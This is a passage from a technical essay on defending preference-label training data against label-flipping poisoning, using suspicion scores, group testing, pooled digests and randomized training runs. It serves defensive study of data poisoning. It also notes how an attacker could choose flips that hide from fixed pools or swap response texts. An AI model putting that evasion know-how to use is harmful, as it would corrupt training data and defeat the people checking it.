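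Honest errors could easily cause an error of that size. If they score as high as flips do, relative to correct labels, a rise in the honest error rate from 13% to 13.3% would move the average about as much as all 300 flips. The review that produced the 13% figure left an uncertainty far larger than 0.3 percentage points.

Correlation between scores also makes flips harder to detect from the sum. Labels on the same topic tend to have correlated scores because the same model computes them from similar text. If the average correlation between two labels' scores is only 0.0001, the standard deviation of the sum more than triples, and the flips move the sum by 0.3 standard deviations instead of 1.1.

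A defender could try to learn the honest distribution from the file itself. Roquain and Verzelen (2019), in *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution*, study this approach to locating unusual observations among n when the ordinary ones are normal with unknown mean and spread. They compare a procedure that estimates both from the data with a standard one that uses the true values. The estimating procedure can match the standard one only when the number of unusual observations is small compared with n/log n.

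For 100,000 labels, n/log n is about 8,700. This limit is only an order of magnitude, but 300 flips are clearly below it, while the 13,261 wrong labels are not. If honest errors also have unusual scores, they distort the estimates far more than the flips do, and the unflipped scores no longer follow a single normal distribution.

### Locating most of the flips

To locate flips, a defender flags every label above some cut-off t. Of the n − k unflipped labels, a fraction of roughly exp(−t²/2) will score above t. Their number falls below k only when t is about √(2 ln(n/k)). Most flips must also score above t, so the near-location boundary is

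τ = √(2 ln(n/k)).

For the running example, this boundary is 3.4, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.992. Jin and Ke (2014) report in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* that below the boundary, even the best method makes about k mistakes in a large dataset, the same as a defender who flags nothing. The result comes from a lower bound by Ji and Jin.

The transition is slightly gradual. *Sharp multiple testing boundary for sparse sequences* (Abraham, Castillo and Roquain, 2021) adds the expected share of flagged labels that are not flips to the expected share of flips that are missed. If τ exceeds the boundary by b, the smallest total that any method can guarantee approaches the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds b. This is 50% at the boundary, 16% one standard deviation above it and 84% one standard deviation below it. Near the boundary, almost all of the total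 is missed flips.

These are limits for very large datasets, but Butucea, Ndaoud and colleagues (2015), in *Variable selection with Hamming loss*, give a formula for any n. The best cut-off is the score at which a label is as likely to be a flip as not. With L = ln(n/k − 1), it is

t = τ/2 + L/τ,

and the expected number of mistakes, counting both missed flips and wrongly flagged labels, is

(n − k)·Φ(−τ/2 − L/τ) + k·Φ(−τ/2 + L/τ).

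The first term counts the wrongly flagged labels and the second the missed flips. For the running example, the formula gives:

| τ | AUC | Flips flagged | Other labels flagged | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 (influence score) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 9 | 5 | 296 |
| 3.4 (near-location boundary) | 0.992 | 150 | 33 | 183 |
| 5.2 | 0.9999 | 280 | 10 | 30 |

The first row describes the defender's actual situation. The best cut-off is 5.5, which almost no label reaches, so the list with the fewest mistakes is empty. The list of 1,035 labels from the previous section caught 38 flips but made 1,259 mistakes, counting both correct labels it included and flips it missed. It may still be worth checking by hand, but it does not locate the flips.

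At the boundary, the score still misses half of the flips. Lowering the cut-off by half a standard deviation finds 57 more flips but also flags about 150 more untampered labels. Reducing the mistakes to a tenth of k, the standard used so far for near location, requires τ = 5.2.

Dependence between scores matters less here than it does for the sum. Butucea and colleagues show that it does not change the expected number of mistakes at a fixed cut-off, and a method that uses the dependence may do better. Penalizing shift parameters may not bring that improvement, since Jin and Ke report that ℓ1 penalties can fall short of the best possible boundary in simple correlated problems, even with ideal tuning.

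### Locating every flip

For an exact list, the lowest-scoring flip must score above the highest-scoring unflipped label. The highest of n − k standard normal scores is about √(2 ln(n − k)), and the lowest of k flips scores about τ − √(2 ln k). Butucea and colleagues prove that the threshold is indeed where the two meet:

τ = √(2 ln(n − k)) + √(2 ln k).

In the running example the two terms are 4.8 and 3.4, so the exact boundary is 8.2. At that boundary, a cut-off of 4.8 gives about 0.2 expected mistakes in the whole dataset. A randomly chosen flip would score below a randomly chosen unflipped label about four times in a billion, so the AUC is very close to 1. The error rate must be this low because the 300 flips and 99,700 other labels form about 30 million pairs, and an exact list requires the flip to score higher in every pair.

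### No single critical fraction

The next table applies the three boundaries to other datasets. A zero in the detection column means k is at least √n, where the formula no longer requires τ to grow with the dataset. The last column is a better guide to detection at these sizes, since it shows how far the sum moves for a score as good as the influence score.

| Labels | Corruption fraction | Flips | τ to detect | τ to nearly locate | τ to locate exactly | Movement of the sum at τ = 1.19 |
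|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 0 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 | 8.5 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 0 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 0 | 3.0 | 9.5 | 12 |
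| 1,000,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 0 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 119 |

The near-location boundary depends only on the corruption fraction, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not make the flips easier to locate, although it does make them easier to detect. If the defender knows the honest distribution and the corruption fraction is 1%, a score with an AUC of 0.80 detects tampering poorly in a dataset of 10,000 labels and very well in one of a million. The defender still cannot identify most of the flips in either dataset.

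Detecting or nearly locating flips requires stronger evidence about each label when flips are rarer. If flips fall from 10% of the labels to 0.1%, the number of unflipped labels per flip rises from 9 to 999, and many more of them will have high scores by chance. Locating the flips exactly, however, becomes slightly harder as they become more common, because each additional flip might score low.

It follows that no corruption fraction separates success from failure for every method. Each quality of score has its own critical fraction. Solving τ² = 2 ln((n − k)/k), Butucea and colleagues' version of the near-location boundary, for k/n gives

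k/n = 1/(1 + exp(τ²/2)).

This threshold is 12% for τ = 2, 1.1% for τ = 3 and 0.03% for τ = 4. A defender with such a score fails to locate most flips when they are rarer than the threshold, whereas ℓ1 minimisation on exact data fails when corruption is more common than its own threshold. The formula gives 33% for τ = 1.19, but the theory assumes that flips are rare, so it should not be trusted there. A real score would probably also lose accuracy as flips became common, because they would distort the model used to compute it.

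### Evidence that is not normally distributed

Real suspicion scores need not be normal, and an AUC gives little information about the highest scores, which matter most. Butucea and colleagues give a rule for any distribution. To minimize mistakes, a defender should flag a label only if its score is at least (n − k)/k times as likely among flips as among other labels. In the running example, that threshold is 332.

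Influence scores on handwritten digits flagged almost 90% of flips and 0.40% of other labels, a ratio of about 225. A label flagged by that test would still be more likely to be unflipped than flipped. The perfect reviewer's ratio is only 7.7, because that reviewer also flags every honest error.

For a check with a yes-or-no result, Butucea and colleagues' formula for the expected number of mistakes is

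(1 − a₁)k + a₀(n − k),

where a₁ is the share of flips that the check flags and a₀ the share of other labels. Even a check that catches every flip improves on an empty list only if a₀ is below 0.3%. To keep mistakes to a tenth of k, it can wrongly flag at most 30 of the 99,700 other labels.

Combining several scores could in principle provide enough evidence to locate the flips. If m independent scores each have a shift of τ, their average, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, has a shift of τ√m. Nine independent scores as good as the influence score would pass the near-location boundary, 20 would reduce the mistakes to a tenth of k, and 48 would pass the exact boundary.

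Scores computed from the same record are not independent in this sense. Averaging many of them reduces the noise in judging which response is better, but if the attacker flipped correct labels at random, averaging could at best make the defender as good as the perfect reviewer.

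## Group testing and the number of pooled tests it needs

Scoring labels one at a time leaves the defender with 100,000 uncertain results. If one test could reliably check a group of labels, a negative result would clear the whole group. Robert Dorfman proposed this for blood samples in 1943, when the US Army was screening recruits for syphilis. Because the disease was rare, he suggested mixing several men's blood and testing the mixture.

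Suppose a similar test exists for labels, such as comparing one hash of the whole group with the hash of an earlier copy. This pooled test is positive if the group contains at least one flip, and negative otherwise. Honest errors do not affect it.

### Testing in several rounds

Dorfman's plan has two rounds. The defender splits the n labels into pools of m and tests each pool, then tests every label in the positive pools separately. In the worst case, all k flips are in different pools, and the total is n/m + km tests. This is smallest when m = √(n/k), which gives 2√(nk) tests. The running example needs pools of 18 labels and about 10,950 tests instead of 100,000.

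A design is adaptive if later pools depend on earlier results, as in Dorfman's second round. It is non-adaptive if the defender fixes all the pools in advance, so the tests can all run at the same time.

More rounds allow larger first pools. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) describes a method called binary splitting, which could start with pools of 256 labels here. A negative result clears all 256. After a positive result, the defender tests half of the pool. If that half is negative, the other half must contain a flip, so either way the search continues in 128 labels. After eight halvings, the defender has found one flip using nine tests, and any labels still unresolved return to the untested set. In the worst case, the running example takes 300 × 9 tests for the flips and 99,700/256 for the other labels, or about 3,090 in total.

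### A design small enough to decode by hand

Take eight labels, A to H, and five pools. Each label joins two pools, and no two labels join the same two.

| Pool | Labels | Result if F is flipped | Result if D and H are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | negative | positive |
| 2 | A, E, F, G | positive | negative |
| 3 | B, E, H | negative | positive |
| 4 | C, F, H | positive | positive |
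| 5 | D, G | negative | positive |

The simplest decoder is COMP, short for combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit. It clears every label that appears in a negative pool and flags the rest. If F is the only flipped label, the three negative pools clear every label except F, so five pooled tests find it instead of eight individual tests.

With D and H flipped, only pool 2 is negative. It clears A, E, F and G, so COMP flags B, C, D and H. B and C are flagged even though they are unflipped, because they appear only in positive pools.

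DD (definite defectives) starts the same way, then looks for positive pools with only one uncleared label, which must be a flip. In pool 5, G is cleared, so D is confirmed. Each of the other positive pools still has at least two uncleared labels, so DD stops there and misses H.

If the test results are correct, COMP never misses a flipped label and DD never flags an untampered one. In this example, the results are enough to improve on both. D explains pools 1 and 5, and H is the only label that explains both pools 3 and 4, so D and H are the smallest set that fits. A third algorithm, SCOMP, finds this set by starting with DD's list and repeatedly adding the label that explains the most unexplained positive pools. On large problems, this greedy search can return the wrong set, and checking every possible set takes too long.

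### The counting bound

T tests with yes-or-no results can produce at most 2^T different patterns of results. There are C(n,k) ways to choose k flips among n labels, and each needs its own pattern, so

T ≥ log₂ C(n,k).

This also holds for adaptive designs. With T tests, where T is less than log2 C(n,k), the chance of identifying the right set is at most 2^T/C(n,k). If T is ten below log2 C(n,k), that chance is at most about one in a thousand.

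For one flip among eight labels, the bound is three tests, and three are enough if the defender knows there is exactly one flip. The defender numbers the labels 0 to 7 in binary and, for each of the three digit positions, pools the labels with a 1 in that position. Each test result gives one binary digit of the flipped label's number, which is 1 if the pool contains the flip and 0 otherwise.

For the running example, the bound is about 2,940 tests. Binary splitting comes within 5% of it.

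The number of tests approaches the bound only if each test supplies nearly one bit of information, so positive and negative results should be about equally likely. Gandikota, Grigorescu and colleagues (2018), in *Nearly Optimal Sparse Group Testing*, derive the pool size from this principle. A pool of m labels contains no flip with probability about e^(−mk/n), which is one half when m = (n/k) ln 2, or 231 labels in the running example. Dorfman's pools of 18 are positive only about 5% of the time, so each supplies about 0.3 bits.

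### The threshold for a single round

In a standard non-adaptive design, each label joins a fixed number of pools at random. Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic and Algorithmic Thresholds for Group Testing*, found exactly how many tests this design needs in large datasets. Write the number of flips as k = n^θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The threshold is

T = max{θ/(ln 2)², (1 − θ)/ln 2} · k ln n.

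As n grows, the best decoder's probability of finding all the flips approaches one with any fixed percentage more tests than this, and zero with any fixed percentage fewer. Aldridge and colleagues report that later work extended the result for fewer tests to all non-adaptive designs.

The term with 1 − θ is the counting bound, simplified for large n. The other term comes from masking. A flip is masked if every pool it joins also contains another flip, because the results would then be the same without it. At the best pool size, a pool contains another flip about half the time, so a flip in L pools is masked with probability 2^(−L). To keep the expected number of masked flips, k·2^(−L), below one, L has to exceed log₂ k. Since T pools of (n/k) ln 2 labels put each label in L = (T/k) ln 2 pools, this requires

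T > k ln k/(ln 2)²,

which is the masking term.

The two terms are equal at θ = 0.41, or about 111 flips in 100,000 labels. With fewer flips, the counting term sets the threshold. The running example has θ = 0.495, so the masking term sets the threshold, at about 3,560 tests. Each label is then in about eight pools of 231 labels each.

These formulas are limits for very large datasets. With 3,560 pools, the expected number of masked flips in the running example is one, so even a perfect decoder would find all 300 only a little more than a third of the time. The last column of the next table gives the estimated number of pools needed for a 95% chance of an exact list, based on the same kind of probability calculation.

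| Decoder | Large-dataset formula | Tests by the formula | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | k ln k/(ln 2)² | 3,560 | 5,400 |
| DD | max{k ln(n/k), k ln k}/(ln 2)² | 3,630 | 5,800 |
| COMP | k ln n/(ln 2)² | 7,190 | 9,060 |

With 3,630 pools, DD would miss nearly a third of the flips, because about 300 untampered labels would still be uncleared and DD can identify a flip only when it is the only uncleared label in a pool. Near location needs fewer pools than an exact list. With 4,000 pools and nine pools per label, DD would miss about 26 flips and flag no untampered labels, which is within the standard of a tenth of k.

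A second round also saves tests. Aldridge and colleagues describe a design in which every label first joins L pools of m labels, and the defender then tests each uncleared label separately. With β = k/n, the average total is

n[L/m + β + (1 − β)(1 − (1 − β)^(m−1))^L].

In the running example, putting each label in seven pools of 220 labels requires about 3,180 tests in the first round and 900 in the second. The total of roughly 4,090 is lower than the total for any one-round method in the last column, and the final list is certain to be exact.

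The best pool size depends on k, the number of flipped labels, which the defender doesn't know. This complication matters more for tampering than for disease, but a bad guess adds only a moderate number of tests. In a slightly different random design, COMP needs 36% more tests if there are twice as many flips as the defender assumed when choosing the pool size, and 21% more if there are half as many.

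An attacker who knows the pools in advance can also choose flips that defeat them. To guarantee that COMP works for every set of 300 flips, the defender would need at least 78,000 pools, according to a bound that Aldridge and colleagues quote. The defender can avoid this by drawing the pools at random after the attack, because the chance of failure is then the same for every set of 300 labels.

### What fast algorithms achieve

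In the running example, the large-dataset formulas for DD and for the best possible decoder with unlimited computing time differ by only 2%. The gap is wider when flips are rarer. For ten flips among 100,000 labels, the formulas give 192 tests for DD and 133 for the best decoder. Researchers had conjectured from simulations that SCOMP would need fewer tests than DD, but Coja-Oghlan and colleagues proved that the two have the same threshold.

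A different design, called spatial coupling, reaches the threshold for non-adaptive tests in a reasonable computing time. It arranges the labels and the pools in a ring of compartments, gives the first few compartments extra tests, and decodes them with DD. The decoder then moves around the ring, using the results from each compartment to decode the next ones. Aldridge and colleagues know of no attempt to use this method in practice. It is plainly meant for huge datasets, since the theory uses √(ln n) compartments, which is only about three for 100,000 labels.

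For the simple random designs, the gap may be unavoidable when flips are very rare. *Statistical and Computational Phase Transitions in Group Testing* (Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues, 2022) studies decoders that may make a few mistakes. In a large dataset, the threshold is k log₂(n/k) tests, about 2,510 in the running example. Slightly more tests are enough in principle to find nearly all the flips, but with slightly fewer, no decoder finds more than a negligible share.

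The known fast algorithms need 1.44 times as many tests as the theoretical limit. The 2022 study shows that, for small θ, a broad class of fast algorithms cannot even tell real test results from coin tosses when the number of tests is just above that limit. This is evidence that fast algorithms need more tests than the limit, but it is not proof, because algorithms outside this class might succeed. An earlier study had predicted from simulations that a random search would succeed down to the limit.

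### When flips are too common for pooling

All these savings depend on flips being rare. Aldridge and colleagues report that if the fraction of corrupted labels stays constant as the number of labels, n, grows, the chance of error for any non-adaptive design with fewer than n tests stays above some fixed positive value. If the number of tests is below n by any fixed percentage, the chance of error approaches one as n grows. In that case, a defender who must find every flip in one round might as well test each label separately.

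Masking is again the reason. To keep the expected number of masked flips below one, each label must join more pools as k grows, and k ln k eventually grows faster than n.

At low corruption fractions, pooling stops saving tests only when the dataset is very large. The saving ends roughly where k ln k/(ln 2)² equals n, where k is the number of flipped labels and n is the total number of labels. At 0.3% corruption, that point is about 10^72 labels, so the limit has no practical effect on the running example. At 10%, it is about 1,200 labels. For a dataset of 100,000 labels, the saving ends at about 5,600 flips, or 5.6%.

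Adaptive pooling works up to much higher fractions of flipped labels. Suppose we test labels in pairs, and each label is independently flipped with probability β and not flipped with probability q = 1 − β.

- With probability q², the pair is negative, and one test settles two labels.
- If the pair is positive, the defender tests the first label. If that label is clean, the second must be a flip, so two tests settle two labels.
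- If the first label is a flip, two tests have settled only one label, and the second goes back to the untested ones.

On average, testing a pair takes 2 − q² tests and settles 1 + q labels. Pairing therefore saves tests only if q² + q > 1, which means the tampered fraction β = 1 − q must be below (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%. Above this fraction, no adaptive method uses fewer tests on average than testing each label separately. For the worst case, separate tests are the best method when at least 36.9% of labels are tampered, and perhaps from one third.

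These limits depend heavily on the test ignoring honest errors. If it reacted to any wrong label, 13.3% of the labels in the running example would trigger it, and a pool of 231 labels would almost always be positive. One round of pooling would save nothing. Binary splitting with pools of four would still need up to 61,500 tests, and only 2.3% of the labels it found would be flips.

### False results and dilution

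COMP and DD clear every label in a pool that tests negative, so one false negative is enough to clear a flipped label. If each label joins 13 pools and 1% of the results that should be positive come out negative, about 12% of the flipped labels will be in at least one pool with a false negative, and the decoder will wrongly clear roughly 37 of the 300.

False positives are much less of a problem. If a fraction φ of the pools that should be negative test positive, COMP needs 1/(1 − φ) times as many tests. For φ = 1%, that adds about 70 tests in the running example.

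When errors of both kinds occur, a decoder can count instead of trusting single results. A noisy version of COMP flags a label if a large enough share of its pools are positive. If every result is wrong with probability ρ, each test supplies at most 1 − h(ρ) bits, where

h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

Dividing the counting bound by this gives at least 3,200 tests for ρ = 1% and 5,880 for ρ = 11%. A single round needs 3,560 tests even without errors, so at ρ = 1% masking is still the stricter limit for non-adaptive designs.

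Errors may also depend on how many flips a pool contains. In the dilution model, the test misses each flip with probability ϑ, so a pool with ℓ flips is positive with probability 1 − ϑ^ℓ. For a small, fixed number of flips, the number of tests grows in proportion to k log n/(1 − ϑ)². A test that misses half of all flips would then need about four times as many pools as one that misses none, though 300 flips may be too many for this rule to be accurate. Among 231-label pools that contain a flip, 69% contain only one, so there is usually no second flip to trigger the test.

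### Limits on pool size

A test may work reliably only on small pools. Gebhard, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2020), in *Near-Optimal Sparsity-Constrained Group Testing*, cite a limit of 80 samples for HIV tests and reported limits of 5 and 64 for COVID-19 tests. They work out the number of tests when no pool may contain more than Γ items. For small pools and θ below one half, as in the running example, a single round takes

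2n/(Γ + 1) tests.

Counting how many labels each pool accounts for shows why. If two labels appear only in the same positive pool, the tests can't distinguish them. Each pool can therefore have at most one label that appears in no other pool, and the other Γ − 1 must each join at least one more. Those shared labels each count at most half toward the pool, so a pool accounts for at most 1 + (Γ − 1)/2 labels.

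With several rounds, the defender can test pools of Γ and split the positive ones, which takes about n/Γ + k log₂ Γ tests.

| Largest pool | One round | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 labels | 33,300 | 20,700 |
| 10 labels | 18,200 | 11,000 |
| 20 labels | 9,500 | 6,300 |

If each pool can hold at most 64 labels, testing in several rounds takes about 3,360 tests, not many more than without a limit. The one-round formula no longer applies to pools this large. It would give 3,080 tests, but any one-round design needs at least 3,560.

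A blood sample can also be used in only a limited number of pools before it runs out. Labels can be copied freely, so this limit need not apply to them.

### Tests that count flips

Some medical tests measure how much virus a pool contains. Banerjee, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Correction of Pooling Matrix Mis-specifications in Compressed Sensing Based Group Testing*, model the results as

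z = Bβ + noise,

where row i of B shows which samples are in pool i and β lists the amount of virus in each sample. If β is 1 for a flip and 0 for any other label, each result is the number of flips in the pool, apart from noise. This is a sparse linear model, so the defender can solve it with ℓ1 penalties.

A test that returns the exact number of flips in a pool gives more information than one that returns yes or no. If a pool contains a random half of all labels, the number of flips in it has mean k/2 and variance k/4, so each count gives about ½ log₂(πek/2) bits. For 300 flips this is 5.2 bits, which lowers the counting bound from 2,940 tests to about 570. A practical method may need considerably more tests than this lower bound, and each test would have to count about 150 flips among 50,000 labels exactly.

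Banerjee and colleagues consider cases where a technician puts the wrong sample in a pool or swaps two results. They give each pool a shift parameter, as R³M does for each label, and use the discrepancies to work out which samples the pools actually contained. The same method could help a defender whose records of the pools contain mistakes.

### Tests that need several flips to react

A test might also be too insensitive to notice a single flip but react reliably to two or more. van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing*, study tests that are positive when a pool contains at least t flips. Let r be the average number of flips per pool, and let N be a Poisson variable with mean r. With q = P(N ≤ t − 1) and s = P(N = t − 1), the random design needs c · k ln(n/k) tests, where c is the smallest value over all r of

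max{1/H(q), θ/(−(1 − θ) r ln(1 − s))}.

H is the entropy h above, but with natural logarithms. Setting t = 1 gives the ordinary threshold. The proof is complete for t = 2, but part of it relies on a conjecture for larger t.

The less sensitive test can need fewer pools. For t = 2 in the running example, the best pools have about 610 labels, and the formula gives 2,690 tests instead of 3,560. The formula can't be exact at this size, because 2,690 is below the counting bound of 2,940, which still applies to tests with yes-or-no results. But a calculation like the one for ordinary tests also gives a saving, with about 4,100 pools needed for a 95% chance of an exact list, compared with 5,400.

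The advantage comes from the larger pools. A flip determines the result of only 29% of its pools instead of half, but each label is in more than two and a half times as many pools for the same number of tests. The formula assumes unlimited computing time, so a fast decoder may lose some of this advantage.

The advantage disappears when few labels are flipped, and threshold tests appear harder to use than ordinary ones when the fraction of corrupted labels is constant. But van der Hofstad and colleagues point out that adding t − 1 known positives to every pool turns a threshold test into an ordinary one. Doctors would need samples from patients known to be positive, but a defender can create known positives by reversing a few trusted labels.

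## What could serve as a pooled test on preference labels

Pooling cuts the running example from 100,000 separate checks to a few thousand tests, but this helps only if the tests are cheap. If a search of n labels takes T pooled tests, pooling pays when

cost of one pooled test < (n/T) × cost of examining one label.

A standard single-round design needs at least 3,560 tests for the running example, so n/T is 28. Pooling therefore saves work only if a test takes less effort than examining 28 labels individually, or about an eighth of the effort of examining all 231 labels in its pool. Blood tests meet this condition because one ordinary test covers the whole mixture. Preference labels can't be mixed, so the defender needs another operation that covers a whole group at once, such as comparing stored digests, training a model on part of the data, or having someone read the pool.

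### Comparing stored digests

A digest is the output of a hash function, often 32 bytes long whatever the size of the data. Integrity checkers such as the Unix program Tripwire store a digest of each file and recompute it later to see whether the file has changed. Di Crescenzo, Jiang and Safavi-Naini (2009) built on this practice with corruption-localising hashing, which also narrows down where the change is.

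Minematsu (2022), in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions and Combinatorial Group Testing*, describes a version that uses pools. For preference labels, it would work like this:

1. Before any tampering, the defender assigns each label to several pools and computes a digest of each pool with a random key.
2. The defender stores the digests where an attacker can't change them.
3. Later, the defender recomputes every digest from the current file. If a pool's old and new digests match, none of its labels has changed.
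4. The defender uses the COMP decoder to turn these results into a list of suspects.

Like any COMP list, it may include unchanged labels. De Bonis and Di Crescenzo (2011), in *A Group Testing Approach to Improved Corruption Localizing Hashing*, judge such a list by its localisation factor, the ratio of its size to the number of actual changes. In the running example, a list of 600 labels that includes all 300 flips would have a factor of 2, with 50% precision and 100% recall.

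A message authentication code is a digest that only the holder of a secret key can compute, so an attacker who alters the data can't produce a matching code. Computing the code for each pool separately means processing the same label many times. *Efficient Message Authentication Codes with Combinatorial Group Testing* (Minematsu, 2015) describes a method that computes the codes for all pools in about the time of a single code. For 10,000 to 100,000 items, it was 8 to 15 times as fast as the conventional method.

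The defender can also sign the list of digests, as in *Modification tolerant signature schemes* (Idalino, Moura and Adams, 2019). Anyone with the signer's public key can then check that the list is genuine, so the defender can distribute it with the dataset. If the attacker changes more labels than the scheme allows for, the list of suspects may become too long, but every label in a pool whose digest matches is still certain to be unchanged.

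Stored digests limit the choice of pools because the defender must compute them before the attack. Later pools can't depend on earlier results, which rules out binary splitting. The defender also can't wait until after the attack to draw the pools, so an attacker who knows them could choose flips that hide one another.

One remedy is a design that works wherever the flips fall. *Partial integrity, authenticity and belongingness using modification-tolerant signature schemes* (Kamers, Zambonin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 12 blocks of data and nine pools. Each block is in three pools and shares at most one of them with any other block. If two blocks are changed, they can make at most two of an unchanged block's pools fail, so at least one still passes and shows that the block is unchanged.

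This is practical for a few changes. With 121 digests, the scheme locates any three changes among 14,641 blocks. The signature grows from 2,420 to 6,326 bytes, and signing takes about 70 milliseconds. But Kamers and colleagues' software handles at most 31 changes, and the same construction does not work well for 300, because each label would have to be in 317 pools and the scheme would need 317² = 100,489 digests, more than one per label.

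The other remedy is to draw the pools at random and keep them secret. The attacker's choice of labels then can't depend on the pools, so the test counts for random designs still apply.

### A signed copy is simpler

In the running example, 3,560 digests of 32 bytes take up 114 kB, while the 100,000 one-bit labels take up 12.5 kB. Each digest is 256 times the size of a label, and that ratio would have to be below 28 for the digests to take less space than a copy of the labels.

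| What the defender stores | Size | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|
| One digest of the whole file | 32 bytes | nothing, but it detects any change |
| Check bits of an error-correcting code | 0.6 kB | up to 300 flips |
| Copy of all labels | 12.5 kB | any number of flips |
| 3,560 pooled digests | 114 kB | all 300 flips, about a third of the time |
| 5,800 pooled digests | 186 kB | all 300 flips, 95% of the time |
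| One digest per record | 3.2 MB | any number of flips or altered texts |

Shorter codes would narrow the gap. With a secret key, three-byte codes would take 10.7 kB and miss a changed pool about once in 17 million comparisons. *Symmetric-Key Corruption Detection* (Minematsu and Kamiya, 2019) uses codes that can be added together, and its storage examples need 15 to 70 times less space than earlier schemes. But a copy of the labels needs no decoder and still works if the attacker flipped 30,000 labels instead of 300.

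For one-bit preference labels, an error-correcting code takes less space than pooling. Idalino and colleagues compare their scheme with one that signs the data and adds check symbols, from which a decoder can restore the original. They find that the two need similar amounts of space in general. With one-bit labels, however, a standard binary code (a BCH code) can correct 300 errors among 100,000 labels with 17 × 300 = 5,100 check bits, or 638 bytes. Few developers need this saving, since a full copy of the labels takes only 12.5 kB.

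Pooled digests make more sense for whole records, since a prompt and two responses may take up several kilobytes. Replacing one digest per record with 3,560 pooled digests cuts the total digest size from 3.2 MB to 114 kB, but even 3.2 MB is tiny compared with the text.

Legitimate edits are a more serious problem for pools. Suppose the developer removes 1% of the records as duplicates and doesn't keep them. About 90% of the pools are then missing at least one record, so their digests no longer match, and about two-thirds of the untouched labels remain under suspicion. Kamers and colleagues warn that adding or deleting one line shifts every later block. A copy that lists each label beside a permanent record number avoids both problems.

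Many files store the two responses as "chosen" and "rejected", so an attacker can flip a label by swapping the texts. The copy should therefore list the responses in an order that doesn't depend on the file, such as alphabetical order, and record which one won. A signature can show whether someone has altered the copy but can't restore it, so the defender should also keep copies in several places.

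A list of changed labels allows repairs and may also help identify the culprit. *Indexing Information for Data Forensics* (Goodrich, Atallah and Tamassia, 2006) describes data structures that reveal which values someone changed. Idalino and colleagues give the example of an altered salary or grade, which can point to the person who benefits. Similarly, 300 flipped labels on one topic would suggest what the attacker wanted.

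Digests and copies don't help against a dishonest annotator. They also don't help against labels changed before the defender created the digest or copy, so the best time to create one is as soon as an annotator submits a label.

### Training on random subsets

A training run can also act as a pooled test. If a model trained on part of the dataset behaves badly, that part presumably contained enough flips to cause the behaviour. This test requires no earlier copy of the labels, so in principle it can expose a dishonest annotator's labels too.

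Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions via Randomized Experiments*, built a method on this idea. They estimate each training example's average marginal effect (AME), which is the average change in a chosen behaviour when the example joins a random subset of the other data. The method has five steps:

1. Pick an inclusion probability p at random from a short list, such as 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Include each example with probability p and train a model on the result. Repeat this M times.
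2. Choose a behaviour and score every trained model on it from 0 to 1. In the poisoning tests, the score was the probability a model gave to the attacker's preferred answer on one manipulated input.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the scores from the contents of the subsets. An included example enters as 1/(√v·p) and an excluded one as −1/(√v·(1 − p)), where v is the average of 1/(p(1 − p)). With unlimited runs, each coefficient would equal the example's AME divided by √v.
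4. Add a LASSO penalty, which makes it possible to fit more examples than there are training runs.
5. Give each example a knockoff, an imitation column of random inclusions that played no part in training. Flag an example only if its coefficient beats its knockoff's by a wide enough margin. Knockoffs that beat real examples by the same margin show how many false alarms to expect.

Using several values of p matters because a few poisoned examples can cause the behaviour. In one experiment, randomly removing up to half of the data made no difference to the attack. Fixing p at 50% reduced recall from 78.9% to 7.8% in a test on handwritten digits.

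The number of runs was c·k·log₂ N, where N is the number of data sources, k is the number of poisoned sources, and c is a constant between 8 and 48. A source could be a single image or everything from one user or web address. "Warm" runs saved time by briefly retraining an existing model instead of starting from scratch.

| Sources searched | Poisoned | Training | Runs | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
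| 4,960 small photographs | 10 | from scratch | 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| 49,970 small photographs | 20 | from scratch | 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | from scratch | 12,490 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| 3,578 writers of digits | 10 | from scratch | 1,890 | 100% | 78.9% |
| 49,970 small photographs | 20 | warm | 14,980 | 99.0% | 64.8% |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | warm | 18,730 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
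| 1,000 sources of book reviews | 11 | warm | 2,630 | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 5,025 web sources of photographs | 5 | warm | 740 | 100% | 78.0% |

The precision is far better than that of any suspicion score tested on preference labels. This is partly due to knockoffs. In the warm runs with 50 poisoned photographs, they raised precision from 76.4% with LASSO alone to 97.5%, while recall fell by only 2.5 points. The handwriting test is the closest to label flipping. Each of the ten poisoned sources contained a copy of one writer's digits, all labelled "6", and the method found 79% of those sources with no false positives.

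The difficulty is the number of training runs. Finding 54% of 50 poisoned photographs took about 12,500 runs. With the same constant, c = 16, the running example would need 16 × 300 × log₂ 100,000, or about 79,700 runs. Since n/T is then only 1.25, the search would be cheaper than reading every preference pair only if a training run cost less than reading 1.25 pairs. If each run took an hour, the search would take nine years on one processor.

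In the 50-photograph test, warm starts cut a run from 108.5 to 7.9 seconds, but the results were noisier. With 20 poisoned photographs and about 2,500 runs, recall was 58.8% with training from scratch and 0.8% with warm starts.

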